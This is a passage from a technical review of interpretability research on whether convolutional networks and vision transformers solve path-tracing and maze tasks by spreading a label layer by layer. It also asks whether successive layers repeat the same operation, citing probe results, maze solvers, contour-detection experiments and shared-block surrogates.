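| None | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |
| One | 98% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Two | 28% | 100% | 36.6% |

The model therefore kept the identity of each dot but lost some of the information about where the line went next. Replacing the nearby lines with other shapes had little effect on its answers, so general clutter does not explain the loss. Larger vision encoders hardly helped, as Probe B gave similar results for encoders with 302 and 411 million parameters in one model family and with 151 and 545 million in another.

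Hong and colleagues also varied how much the nearby lines resembled the target. When these lines ran parallel to the target and matched its colours at the second and third dots, the model was correct 76.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% when they differed in both direction and colours. In the encoder's early and middle blocks, attention's preference for the true next dot over similar dots on the other lines was also weakest when the lines were most alike.

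In monkeys, a nearby curve delays the spreading label but doesn't stop it. The drop in probe B's accuracy looks more like a loss than a delay, because it affected even the strongest encoder block. However, the probe misses some of the information the model can use. With no other lines nearby, the probe identified the next colour only 57.0% of the time, yet the model traced every line correctly. The missing information must have been available in another form, at another position, or later in the computation.

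Probe B also tests only one dot ahead. The model writes its answer one colour at a time, so it could use each colour to look up the next without any layer representing the whole line. To measure how far ahead the model represents the line, an experimenter would have to train probes for dots two or more places ahead and check whether probes for more distant dots first succeed in later layers.

The written reasoning of some models suggests that they can also abandon tracing. On loose spirals, GPT-5.4 listed the dots in order along the line. On tight ones, it divided the spiral into rings and tried to work out how they connected. Turning on reasoning raised its accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points, and at least part of that gain may have come from reconstructing the shape instead of following the line.

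## What convolutional networks trained on contours and mazes have shown

Few researchers have studied how convolutional networks trained on contours and mazes work internally. In the clearest case, a small maze network learned to spread a label, although its design allowed few other solutions.

### A maze network with a visible label

Ringel and de Bem's network is easy to inspect because every layer outputs a picture of the maze, with one number per cell. The picture at layer *n* is

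*H*ₙ = σ(*K* ∗ *H*ₙ₋₁ + *k* · *I* + *b*).

*I* is the maze, with 1 for an open cell and 0 for a wall, and *H*₀ marks the start. The symbol ∗ means convolution with the 3 by 3 filter *K*, *k* and *b* are single numbers, and σ is the sigmoid. After the last layer, a simple classifier uses the whole picture to classify the maze as solvable or unsolvable.

Ringel and de Bem proved that, with their hand-written weights, each layer performs exactly one step of breadth-first search. A layer's output at a cell depends on nine cells of the previous picture and one cell of the maze, each on or off, which makes 1,024 combinations. The output is off in the 512 combinations where the cell is a wall and in the 16 where the cell is open but neither it nor any of its four neighbours has the label. It is on in the remaining 496.

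The trained networks had to learn suitable weights from the answers alone. Three of seven runs succeeded on 16 by 16 mazes. In those three, activity spread from the start through the open cells in a checkerboard pattern instead of a solid region. A probe trained on a single cell could therefore detect no label there even after the activity had spread past it.

Ringel and de Bem attribute the remaining error of about 9% to the checkerboard, which can skip the goal. The 16-layer limit probably contributed too, since even perfect spreading would have missed longer routes.

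Ringel and de Bem call this a deep feedforward network, but its layers appear to share their weights. They don't say so, but *K*, *k* and *b* have no layer number in their equation, and they describe each trained network by a single set of values. If so, the stack has only 11 adjustable numbers, and the classifier adds another 514. Every layer would then perform the same operation by design, and the experiment could only test whether training produces a label that advances from layer to layer.

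Even that test favoured spreading. The network had one number per cell and a filter that reached only adjacent cells, so it could not store the separate segments needed for segment joining. The result shows that training on answers can produce a moving front in a stack of layers, but a network with many channels and separate weights in each layer might learn a different method.

### Why training can miss the spreading solution

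All 14 runs that allowed negative weights ended with errors of 44% or more, because the networks did not use the starting point. Ringel and de Bem then tried to force the networks to use it. For each maze, they picked five starting points with a route to the goal and five without, so the networks could not predict the answer from the layout alone. Training on these examples made the results worse. The networks scored 50%, and their last layer hardly responded to the starting point.

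Ringel and de Bem explain this with what they call a wall of noise. Suppose the last layer's activity has one part that depends on the start, with strength α, and another that depends only on the maze, with strength β. While both are weak, the score that training is meant to raise grows in proportion to α and falls in proportion to β², so the network can improve only if α outgrows β².

The difficulty is that the network must preserve information about the start through every layer, whereas it receives the maze again at each one. If activity is correlated over a distance of χ cells in a maze of side *L*, then α scales as e^(−*L*/χ) and β as e^(−1/χ). With *L* = 16 and χ = 2, these factors are about 0.0003 and 0.6. The penalty β² is then about a thousand times the reward α, so training pushes both α and β back towards zero.

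To check this, Ringel and de Bem followed 100 random paths through the space of possible weights, from a network that ignored the start mark to one with a checkerboard front. Near the first network, α was always less than e⁻³⁰ times β². The general argument is still a conjecture, and it may apply less to ResNets, whose skip connections can carry the start mark through many blocks unchanged.

High accuracy would not prove that a network had learned the exact rule. False labels arise mainly in large open areas, which are rare, and a finite set of mazes may contain no area large enough to trigger one. A network with slightly wrong weights can therefore score perfectly on that set and then fail abruptly on a larger one. Ringel and de Bem calculate that in large mazes the error grows as the density of false labels to the power 5/91, so reducing that density a thousandfold would remove only about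 a third of the errors.

Ordinary ResNets may take a similar shortcut on a related task. *Machine learning the 2D percolation model* (2021) describes pretrained ResNets that had to judge whether a connected cluster of occupied cells spans a random grid. They misclassified about 5% of the grids. Most errors were spanning grids with a low density of occupied cells and non-spanning grids with a high density. A network that only counted occupied cells would make the same mistakes. *The percolating cluster is invisible to image recognition with deep learning* (2023) makes the point more strongly in its title.

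### Equal accuracy at equal depth

Schwarzschild and colleagues' maze solvers are closer to the networks in question, because the feedforward versions are ResNets with separate weights in every block. Each solver has one convolution at the start, three at the end, and residual blocks of four convolutions each in between, so the effective depth is 8 with one block and 44 with ten. The recurrent version repeats a single block. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained separate solvers for each maze size, with 50,000 mazes for training and 10,000 for testing.

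At equal effective depth, the two versions were almost equally accurate, and both kept improving after their receptive fields covered the whole maze. To separate depth from receptive field further, Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with dilated filters. These have the usual nine weights but space them farther apart, which widens the receptive field without adding layers or parameters. The dilated solvers correctly solved these percentages of the small mazes:

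| Effective depth | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 75.07 | 90.41 | 94.70 | 95.19 |
| Feedforward | 75.59 | 90.58 | 93.84 | 95.00 |

Dilation improved accuracy, but the solvers still gained about 20 percentage points between depths 8 and 20. The added layers must therefore do something besides widening the receptive field. Spreading and dead-end filling would explain the gain equally well, because more layers would move the label farther in the first case and remove longer branches in the second. The averages mix mazes with short and long routes, so they don't show which mazes the shallow solvers failed.

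Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the internal features of recurrent and feedforward networks, but only for image classification. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, an eight-layer feedforward network scored 0.843 against its recurrent counterpart and 0.819 against a four-layer feedforward network, a small difference. The linear classifiers and the pictures of what each filter responds to also came from networks trained to recognize objects. The maze result therefore concerns only accuracy, and two networks can be equally accurate while using different methods.

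Comparing a network's outputs with those of a known algorithm can reveal more than its accuracy does. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* compares DT-Net, a recurrent solver, with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of varying size, some with loops. With the start in a dead end, the two outputs matched 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues' test set could not have revealed such shared mistakes, because its mazes have no loops and dead-end filling never fails on mazes without loops.

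### Channels that mark the goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a deeper maze network, with 15 convolutional layers, that plays a game in which a mouse must reach a piece of cheese. The network receives a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each possible move, rather than drawing a route. During training, the cheese was always within a 5 by 5 area in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes moves the mouse to that corner anyway.

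About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activity marked the location of the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze. They then checked whether the most likely move changed at a fork where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place.

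The 11% figure is more informative about path tracing. The second maze had different walls, so the route to the cheese would usually have differed too. If the 11 channels had contained the route, replacing them should often have changed the move even when the cheese was in the same place. The channels seem to represent mainly the location of the cheese and little about the route to it.

Mini and colleagues also found that raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer, in a single channel, often made the mouse head for the corresponding part of the maze. They measured the effect by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to a target square. On 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also carry information about its location.

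The later layers evidently turn a marked location into a move, but Mini and colleagues did not investigate how. The layers might trace a route through the maze or rely partly on a rough direction. Two results suggest the second possibility. The mouse was harder to redirect when the target was farther from the usual path to the top right corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese also helped predict whether the mouse would go for it, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the distance along the path.

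In the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues, by contrast, path channels mark the planned route itself. On a 40-by-40 level, activity along the route faded after 10 to 15 squares. Activity at the goal alone can't reveal such a limit, because it doesn't extend along the route.

### Colouring a region or counting crossings

In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (2021), Villalobos, Štih and colleagues studied a task in which each image contains a single closed curve and the network must label every other pixel as inside or outside it. The task has two well-known solutions, one sequential and one parallel.

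The sequential solution, colouring, labels the border of the image as outside and spreads that label to neighbouring pixels, stopping at the curve. This is the spreading rule with many starting points. It needs more steps the farther the outside region winds in from the border, but always fewer than *N*² on an image *N* pixels wide.

The parallel solution draws a straight line, or ray, from a pixel to the edge of the image and counts how often it crosses the curve. The pixel is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. Places where the ray touches the curve without crossing it don't count. In a tight spiral, colouring has to follow the winding gap to the centre, whereas a ray cuts straight across the turns.

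Villalobos and colleagues showed that small networks can implement both methods. For colouring, they used a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory at every pixel, and needed only one 3 by 3 filter. For ray crossing in an *N* by *N* image, they used a feedforward network with log₂(*N*) dilated layers followed by two ordinary ones. This network has eight layers for a 64 by 64 image, while colouring a tight spiral of that size could take hundreds of steps.

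They then trained both kinds of network on 42 by 42 pixel images, with 95,000 training images for each of three families of curves. A dilated feedforward network, a U-Net and a two-layer LSTM were almost 100% accurate on new curves from the family they were trained on, but none worked on curves from a different family. Colouring and ray crossing both work on any closed curve, so the networks had not learned either method.

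To find out what the dilated network had learned instead, Villalobos and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated individual units. One unit in the second layer responded to close parallel lines, and one in the sixth layer responded to the empty space at the centre of a spiral. These images are weak evidence by themselves, because a unit may also respond to other things. But features specific to one family of curves would explain why the network failed on the others.

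The recurrent network, an LSTM, learned colouring only after its training was changed. When trained on large images, it spread the outside label from the border and also from the curve in both directions, so the label leaked inside. Villalobos and colleagues then trained it on random curves in 18 by 18 images and ran it for more steps on the large ones. It labelled every pixel correctly in at least 80% of the images from each family, compared with less than 40% in two of the three families after training on large images. Its output at successive steps showed the outside label advancing from the border and stopping at the curve.

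The earlier failure does not seem to be due to too short a reach. Villalobos and colleagues extended the network's reach by giving it more steps per image, while keeping the training images small, and it generalized worse. They blame the difficulty of training through a long series of steps. A 152-layer ResNet faces the same difficulty, though its skip connections reduce it.

The feedforward networks in this study were too shallow to colour one pixel per layer, so their failure doesn't show what a much deeper network would learn. But it does add a third possibility besides spreading and general parallel algorithms, which is that a network can be nearly perfect on images from one generating program by recognizing features typical of that program. A single program also generates all the Pathfinder images, so accuracy on new Pathfinder images can't rule this out.

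### Detecting a contour without tracing it

*A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a feedforward convolutional network groups the pieces of a contour. Each image contains 256 small striped patches on a slightly irregular 16 by 16 grid. In half of the images, 12 of the patches line up to form a contour. In the matching images, the same 12 patches keep their positions but point in random directions. The network's task is to detect whether a contour is present.

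The main network was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with five convolutional layers. Doshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer. With random weights, accuracy never exceeded 60%. After AlexNet had learned to recognize objects, accuracy was highest in the later layers, peaking at 68%. Fine-tuning on the contour task raised the peak to 94.3%.

Doshi and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each layer at which they attached a classifier. The network with its classifier at the second convolutional layer reached 59.6%, and the one with its classifier after the last convolutional stage reached 91.5%. Because these figures come from different networks, they measure how well a network can do with a given number of layers, but not how information about the contour builds up from layer to layer within the best network.

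The successful network depended on the alignment of the patches. When Doshi and colleagues shifted the contour's patches sideways by 8 pixels, without changing their directions or approximate spacing, accuracy fell almost to chance. Maps of the pixels that most affected the decision also highlighted the contour when the classifier was attached to a late layer, but hardly did so when it was attached to the second layer.

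To test the role of receptive fields, Doshi and colleagues built "PinholeNets", which have the same number of layers and filters as AlexNet but much smaller receptive fields. With the classifier at the fifth convolutional layer, the results after fine-tuning were:

| Network | Receptive field at layer 5 (pixels) | Contour detection |
|---|---|---|
| P11 | 11 × 11 | 52.33% |
| P17 | 17 × 17 | 57.00% |
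| P31 | 31 × 31 | 61.83% |
| P33 | 33 × 33 | 70.66% |
| AlexNet | 195 × 195 | 88.83% |

The patches are about 32 pixels apart, so the receptive field of a unit in the two smallest PinholeNets can contain at most one. Moving the classifier to a later layer, where every unit covers the whole image, barely helped these two networks. It helped the larger PinholeNets more, but AlexNet still did best. The convolutional layers therefore have to combine neighbouring patches first and then combine the results over larger and larger areas, because covering the whole image only at the end is not enough.

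A version of AlexNet trained for half as long recognized objects about as well as the PinholeNets but still reached 89.33% on contours, so AlexNet's advantage did not come from better object recognition.

Doshi and colleagues propose that early layers pick out possible pieces of a contour everywhere at once, and later layers discard accidental alignments. In this account, no label moves from one end of the contour to the other. But their task doesn't require a label to spread, because it has no marked start and at most one contour. A network could answer correctly after finding enough aligned neighbours, without determining that the first and last patches belong to the same curve.

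Every Pathfinder image contains two long contours, whatever the correct answer, so detecting a contour is useless unless the network also keeps the two apart. A Pathfinder network has to link neighbouring dashes whichever algorithm it uses, and Doshi and colleagues show that a feedforward network can learn that step. Their experiments do not determine what happens to the links afterwards.

Doshi and colleagues' comparison with people also weakens one argument for recurrence, which is that a recurrent network matched human mistakes on Pathfinder better than the ResNets did. When they fine-tuned AlexNet only on gently bending contours, with turns of 20 degrees between patches, its responses to individual image pairs correlated with human accuracy at 0.77, where the consistency of the human answers limited the possible correlation to about 0.79. Fine-tuning on a broad range of bends instead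 gave a correlation of only 0.19. Human-like mistakes can therefore come from the choice of training images, without recurrence.

### The missing layer-by-layer reading of Pathfinder networks

As of late 2026, searches of arXiv had turned up no layer-by-layer analysis of a ResNet trained on Pathfinder or cABC. Lüddecke and Ecker analysed how their narrow ResNet's performance depends on model complexity and the number of training images. Linsley and colleagues compared accuracy across depths, and Kim and colleagues added a comparison with human decisions. None of these studies measured, at each layer, how far along a contour the activations distinguish dashes connected to a marked end from dashes on the other contour. Without that measurement, no one can say whether this distance grows by one dash per block, multiplies from block to block, or appears all at once near the output. The studies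 also did not include an intervention to show that the network's answer depends on such a signal.

Accuracy at different depths is weak evidence of whether a label spreads layer by layer. In Kim and colleagues' study, ResNet-50 solved the 14-dash task and ResNet-18 did not, but the two networks have about the same number of chances to pass a label to a neighbouring position. The residual blocks of both contain sixteen 3 by 3 convolutions. ResNet-50's additional layers are 1 by 1 convolutions, which process each position separately and so cannot move a label sideways. Kim and colleagues also found that a wider ResNet-18 did better on Pathfinder, even though widening adds channels and does not add steps in which a label could spread.

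ResNet-152 has more steps in which to spread a label than ResNet-18, with fifty 3 by 3 convolutions in its blocks. But it also has far more parameters, so its success doesn't show whether the extra steps were the cause.

Doshi and colleagues came closest to measuring the spread of a label layer by layer in a convolutional network. They also trained linear classifiers on the layers of a ResNet-50 that had learned only to recognize objects, and these classifiers detected contours with at most about 69% accuracy. The images had no marked start, so the results don't show how far a label spreads along a contour by each layer.

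*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports results from probes at every layer that classify parts of an image as figure or background. On natural images, probes of the early layers did better than chance. On synthetic images designed to test whether the probes generalize, those early-layer probes fell to about chance, which suggests that they had relied on features that tend to accompany figures. A probe for connection on Pathfinder could fail in the same way, for example by treating dashes close to the marked end as connected to it.

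Attention maps have a similar weakness. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) shows an attention head that links separated regions along an implied contour. The paper cautions that attention weights alone can't show that these links cause the model to complete the line. Nor can they distinguish grouping from a preference for regions with the same orientation and appearance.

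## Whether successive layers repeat the same operation

Claim (b), that successive layers perform the same operation, needs its own evidence because it can be true or false whether or not a label advances. Most research on it has used object-recognition networks, so the results apply only indirectly to path tracing.

### From unrolled recurrence to refinement

The idea that a ResNet repeats itself is almost as old as ResNets. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, considered a network in which every block computes the same correction *K*. After *n* blocks, its state is

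*h*ₙ = (*I* + *K*)ⁿ *h*₀,

where *I* copies the state unchanged, *h*₀ is the starting state, and the power means applying the bracket *n* times. A recurrent network that applies the same bracket at every time step computes the same thing, whereas an ordinary ResNet has a different *K* in each block.

Liao and Poggio conjectured that very deep networks work well mainly because they can model the recurrent computations that recognition requires. As evidence, they found that sharing weights across layers reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one of their networks had 2,365,962 parameters without sharing and 297,994 with it. The small loss in accuracy shows that a repeated operation is nearly good enough for the task, but not that an ordinary ResNet, which can do something different in each block, learns to repeat one.

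In the equation, the image enters only at the start, so a repeated block would have to keep the map of the path intact in its state while it spread a label. The state also has to stay the same size, because a block can't do the work of one that uses a different grid. A standard ResNet-152 has four stages of 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks, each with a coarser grid than the last. The same operation can therefore repeat across at most 36 blocks, in the third stage, where a Pathfinder image has shrunk to a grid about ten cells wide.

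In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed a weaker view to explain puzzling experiments by Veit and colleagues, who had removed single layers from trained networks. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, removing any layer raised the error on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, which is chance level. Removing almost any layer of a ResNet had little effect, as did many reorderings of the layers within a stage.

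Greff and colleagues suggested that the blocks in a stage all estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the others improve it, so the network can manage without one of them. If *a*ₖ is a feature's value after block *k* and *A* is the value it is heading for, their condition is that the error averages out to zero over many images:

E[*a*ₖ − *A*] = 0.

In a 50-layer ResNet shown 5,000 photographs, the average error was close to zero in the first three stages, but not in the fourth. The spread of the errors also shrank from block to block, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If *A* is the value after the stage's last block, the errors will tend to shrink even if the corrections are unrelated, because fewer corrections remain after each block.

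A spreading label would fail this test. In the serpentine maze, 16 of the 31 corridor cells have the label after 15 layers. The other 15 are still at 0 and will end at 1, so the average error is −15/31, or about −0.48. The error stays below zero until the last layer because the spreading rule only switches cells on. A network can therefore repeat one operation exactly without refining an estimate in Greff and colleagues' sense.

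Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, concluded that early blocks build new features and later ones refine them. In a ResNet with ten blocks on a single grid, the first few blocks made large changes relative to the state they received, and the later ones made much smaller changes. Removing the first block ruined the network's accuracy, whereas removing most of the later ones had little effect. The difference between early and later blocks was smaller in networks with several stages, where the layers that connect the stages can build some of the new features.

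They also gave refinement a more precise meaning. Let *L* be the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a small correction *F*, the change in the loss is approximately

*F* · ∂*L*/∂*h*,

so training favours corrections that make this product negative. In the trained networks it was negative on average for every block, and most clearly so for the later ones. But two blocks can both reduce the loss while doing quite different things, so this doesn't establish claim (b) either.

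Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this more directly by running the last block of a 110-layer ResNet an extra 20 times. This made the activations explode, so the researchers scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but the loss over the whole test set got worse.

They then trained networks in which all the blocks from the fifth onward in each stage shared their weights. These networks performed badly until they gave each repetition its own batch normalization, which rescales activations using their average and spread over many images. The resulting 110-layer network had an error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.99% for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters and 6.13% for an ordinary 110-layer one. Because each repetition had its own rescaling, the blocks that shared weights did not perform exactly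 the same operation. Liao and Poggio had also found that sharing the normalization statistics across time steps usually hurt performance.

### Three indices of iterative convergence

In 2024, Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte, in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, turned these experiments into measurements. They argued that an iterative method has two properties. It repeats the same computation, and it converges, meaning that it stays near the answer once it gets there. They defined three indices:

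- The Convergence Index measures how early the answer is available. The experimenter skips the remaining blocks in a stage, passes the current state on, and records the classification error. The index is 0 if the error is at chance after every block and 1 if it reaches its final value after the first.
- The Recurrence Index compares the effect of removing each block with the effect of removing the last one. If all the blocks do the same thing, it shouldn't matter which one is missing, and the index is 1.
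- The Divergence Index measures how much the error grows when the last block of a stage runs up to 16 extra times. It is close to 0 for a method that stays at its answer.

Suppose a 30-layer network spreads a label one cell per layer, and half of its test mazes connect the two marks, with path distances distributed evenly from 1 to 30. Reading the answer at an earlier layer misses every path that the label hasn't finished crossing, so accuracy rises steadily with depth and the Convergence Index is about 0.5. Removing any one layer shortens the label's spread by exactly one cell, so the Recurrence Index is 1. Running the last layer again changes no answers, so the Divergence Index is 0.

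Lippl and colleagues measured six copies of a ResNet with three stages of 16 blocks each, trained on CIFAR-10. Every stage approached its final estimate smoothly, and the Recurrence Index was close to 1. But no stage was robust to extra repetitions. The networks moved towards the answer in steps and moved past it if the steps continued. Lippl and colleagues concluded that ResNets can express iterative methods but don't learn them when trained in the usual way on such tasks.

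The same behaviour is clear in a toy problem, where a small ResNet was trained to undo a function that multiplied one number by 3/2 and another by 3/4. The network reached the right answer, then overshot it when the last block was run again. A version with identical weights in every block also overshot.

The toy result matters for claim (b) because the second network performed the same operation at every step by construction and still failed to converge. The hGRU of Linsley and colleagues also repeats one operation, and its segmentation of Pathfinder contours deteriorated after the six steps it was trained for. A high Divergence Index is therefore evidence against convergence but little evidence about whether the layers repeat an operation.

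The Recurrence Index is closer to claim (b), but a score near 1 is ambiguous. The ResNets scored well because removing any block except the first had a negligible effect on accuracy. Blocks that each did something different but unnecessary would produce the same score. The index should be more informative on a path-tracing task that requires every layer, because a network that spreads labels would fail on its longest paths if it lost even one.

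### Pushing blocks to become alike

Lippl and colleagues also asked whether ResNets would do better if training encouraged them to repeat an operation. Their method, soft gradient coupling, makes the blocks in a stage more alike without forcing them to be identical. Training normally changes each block's weights according to its own gradient, *g*ₜ, which shows how the loss depends on those weights. Soft coupling mixes this with the average gradient of all the blocks in the stage, *ḡ*:

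(1 − λ)*g*ₜ + λ*ḡ*.

Suppose two blocks have gradients of 4 and 0 for the same weight. Their average is 2, so with λ = 0.5 the blocks use 3 and 1 instead. With λ = 0 they train independently, while with λ = 1 they receive the same update and remain identical, because they start with the same weights. At any value below 1, the blocks can still learn different operations, but they are more likely to end up similar.

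Stronger coupling generally made the networks converge faster and diverge less, although this trend did not continue all the way to identical weights. Stronger coupling also reduced accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Digitclutter, a task that involves recognizing several partly overlapping digits. With intermediate coupling, networks with more channels lost less accuracy.

In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, limiting how strongly each block's correction could respond to a change in its input almost eliminated divergence, but the error rate rose in nearly every network.

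Object recognition is a poor test of whether repetition helps, because a network can recognize most objects directly, even when they are partly covered. Lippl and colleagues make this point and name Pathfinder and cABC as tasks that might require iteration over long distances, but they tested neither.

### Replacing twelve layers with two blocks

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) propose that the layers of a trained vision transformer form a few phases of neighbouring layers, and that a single repeated block can replace all the layers in a phase. This seems to contradict the conclusion of Lippl and colleagues.

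To find the phases, they compared every pair of layers by measuring how closely each image patch's activations pointed in the same direction in both. They then used an algorithm to divide the layers into a chosen number of consecutive groups, making the layers within each group as similar as possible. In the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, the best division into two phases was layers 1 to 7 and layers 8 to 12.

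Similar activations don't prove that layers perform similar operations. In a residual network, neighbouring layers will look alike whenever each adds only a small correction, whatever the correction does. Jacobs and colleagues therefore built a shared-block surrogate, which they call Raptor. It has one new block for each phase and repeats that block as many times as the phase has layers. They trained it to reproduce DINOv2's activations after every layer, in two stages:

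1. They trained each block separately on its own phase. At first, the block partly practised on DINOv2's true activations, predicting one layer from the one before. Over the first five rounds of training, they phased this out until the block worked only from its own predictions.
2. They connected the blocks and trained the whole surrogate to reproduce all 12 layers, with each step starting from the output of the previous one.

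A three-block surrogate trained only on the true activations scored 3.9% on ImageNet, because small errors accumulated when it ran on its own outputs. Adding training on its own predictions raised the score to 72.7%, and the full procedure raised it to 83.0%.

Jacobs and colleagues then trained linear probes on the final activations. One set of probes had to classify whole photographs, and another had to assign every part of an image to an object or surface. The second task, called ADE20k, has a score based on how well the predicted and true regions overlap:

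| Network | Photographs classified correctly | Region overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 |
| Surrogate, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 |
| Surrogate, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 |
| DINOv2, small version | 80.9% | 44.6 |
| DINOv2, version that the surrogates copied | 84.5% | 47.5 |

The two-block surrogate kept 96% of DINOv2's accuracy on whole photographs but only 83% of its score on regions, where even the four-block surrogate scored lower than the small version of DINOv2. Path tracing depends on detailed information about each position, so the region scores are probably the better guide to how well such a surrogate would do at path tracing.

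An experiment on DINOv2's layers gives more direct evidence for the phases because it involved no new training. Replacing one, two or three layers with others from the same phase preserved accuracy, but replacing them with layers from another phase destroyed it. This leaves some doubt about what the interchangeable layers do, because a network may also tolerate a replacement layer that does very little.

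### How both findings can hold

Lippl and colleagues' main negative result is that ResNets do not stay at the answer when a block runs extra times. Jacobs and colleagues never required this, and their two-phase surrogate runs its first block exactly seven times and its second exactly five. The studies largely agree on whether blocks are interchangeable, since the ResNets had a Recurrence Index close to 1.

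The two studies also used very different networks. Lippl and colleagues' main measurements come from narrow ResNets with 48 blocks, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. DINOv2 is a much wider transformer with 12 layers, trained on a far larger collection of images. Neither study shows what its result would have been with the other's network.

The surrogate's blocks are new, which limits what they reveal about the original layers. A single block with enough capacity can perform different operations on different inputs. In DINOv2, activations grow steadily with depth, so their size could indicate which layer a block should imitate. Jacobs and colleagues also gave each block the layer number, which it used to rescale its output. This raised the three-block surrogate's accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% at that point in their series of tests.

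If the layers of a maze network pass a label in different directions, with no repeating order, one shared block could still reproduce the whole stack perfectly by looking up the direction for each layer number. A perfect match therefore wouldn't show that the original layers all perform the same operation. Even if the layer number could only rescale the block's outputs, the block could compute all the directions at once and use the layer number to select one.

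Surrogates reproduced the activations of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. Part of the similarity between layers therefore comes from the architecture, so a surrogate's good fit can't by itself show that training led a network to repeat an algorithm. But training can also make layers more alike, as happened when Jacobs and colleagues randomly skipped layers while training small transformers. The surrogates then fitted better too. This makes sense, because a layer that is often skipped can't be the only one that performs an operation the network needs.

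None of the studies discussed so far in this section used path tracing. A surrogate that reproduced an ordinary ResNet trained on Pathfinder would be interesting, but high average accuracy would not be enough to show this, because the surrogate could classify most images correctly and still fail on the longest contours, where repeated spreading matters most.

### What sharing weights changes on mazes

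For mazes, the evidence on repetition comes from networks designed to repeat a block. Schwarzschild's group had found that recurrent and feedforward networks of equal effective depth were almost equally accurate on mazes of the size they were trained on. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) then reported a difference between the two kinds of network on larger mazes.

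They trained feedforward and recurrent ResNets on mazes of 9 by 9 cells and tested them on mazes of 13 by 13. There was no batch normalization, so the recurrent networks' repeated block really did perform the same operation each time. Both kinds of network solved more than 97% of new small mazes. On the large mazes, they solved these percentages:

| Effective depth | 20 | 24 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
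| Recurrent | 12.66 | 14.02 | 19.95 | 22.96 | 29.72 |
| Feedforward | 7.94 | 12.43 | 14.67 | 17.71 | 22.53 |

The feedforward networks could have learned the same weights in every block and so matched the recurrent ones. Their lower scores suggest that they learned somewhat different solutions. Linsley and colleagues found similar evidence on Pathfinder, where a feedforward control with separate parameters for each step marked contours less accurately than the hGRU.

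This evidence against claim (b) is still indirect. A network could have learned nearly the same operation in every block, with small differences that did no harm on the training mazes but added up on larger ones. The scoring may also have favoured the recurrent networks, because Schwarzschild and colleagues used the output from whichever iteration had the highest confidence, while a feedforward network produces only one output.

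The larger advantage of repeating an operation is that the experimenter can run more iterations after training. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the large mazes when run for 20 iterations, and more than 70% when run for 25. To extend an ordinary ResNet this way, the experimenter would first have to choose which of its blocks to repeat.

Growth in the receptive field does not seem to explain such gains from extra iterations. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked this on a simpler task, in which the network reads a string of bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Recurrent networks trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 90% of 40-bit strings when given extra iterations. Feedforward networks with receptive fields as large as those of the recurrent networks at 16 iterations did far worse. Even feedforward networks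 with up to 528 layers solved at most 53%.

The bit task resembles following a straight corridor, although it isn't path tracing because there is no path to find. In the example that Schwarzschild and colleagues show, the answers settled from the start of the string to the end, reaching the last of 40 bits at iteration 11, or about 3.6 positions per iteration. This is close to the maximum of four, since each iteration contains four convolutions that each reach one position to either side.

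In one maze example, by contrast, the outputs look more like elimination of candidate routes than like a label advancing, though a single example can't identify the algorithm. The network was trained with six iterations. At iteration 4, its output showed two routes leading away from one of the two marked squares. Over the next iterations, it became more confident about one route and less confident about the other, until the output was correct at iteration 7. By iteration 9, a few pixels had changed and the answer was wrong again. The network repeats the same operation by design, which leaves claim (a) open.

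### Where added iterations stop helping

Later recurrent networks kept working for much longer. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* examines two of them, DT-Net and PI-Net, both trained on 9 by 9 mazes. Their training discouraged them from depending on a fixed number of iterations. DT-Net often had to continue from a state it had reached after a random number of iterations. PI-Net was trained with different starting states and numbers of iterations so that it would learn to reach the same result from any of them.

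With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but noticeably worse on those larger than 59 by 59. Its accuracy was the same after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations, which suggests that it had already converged.

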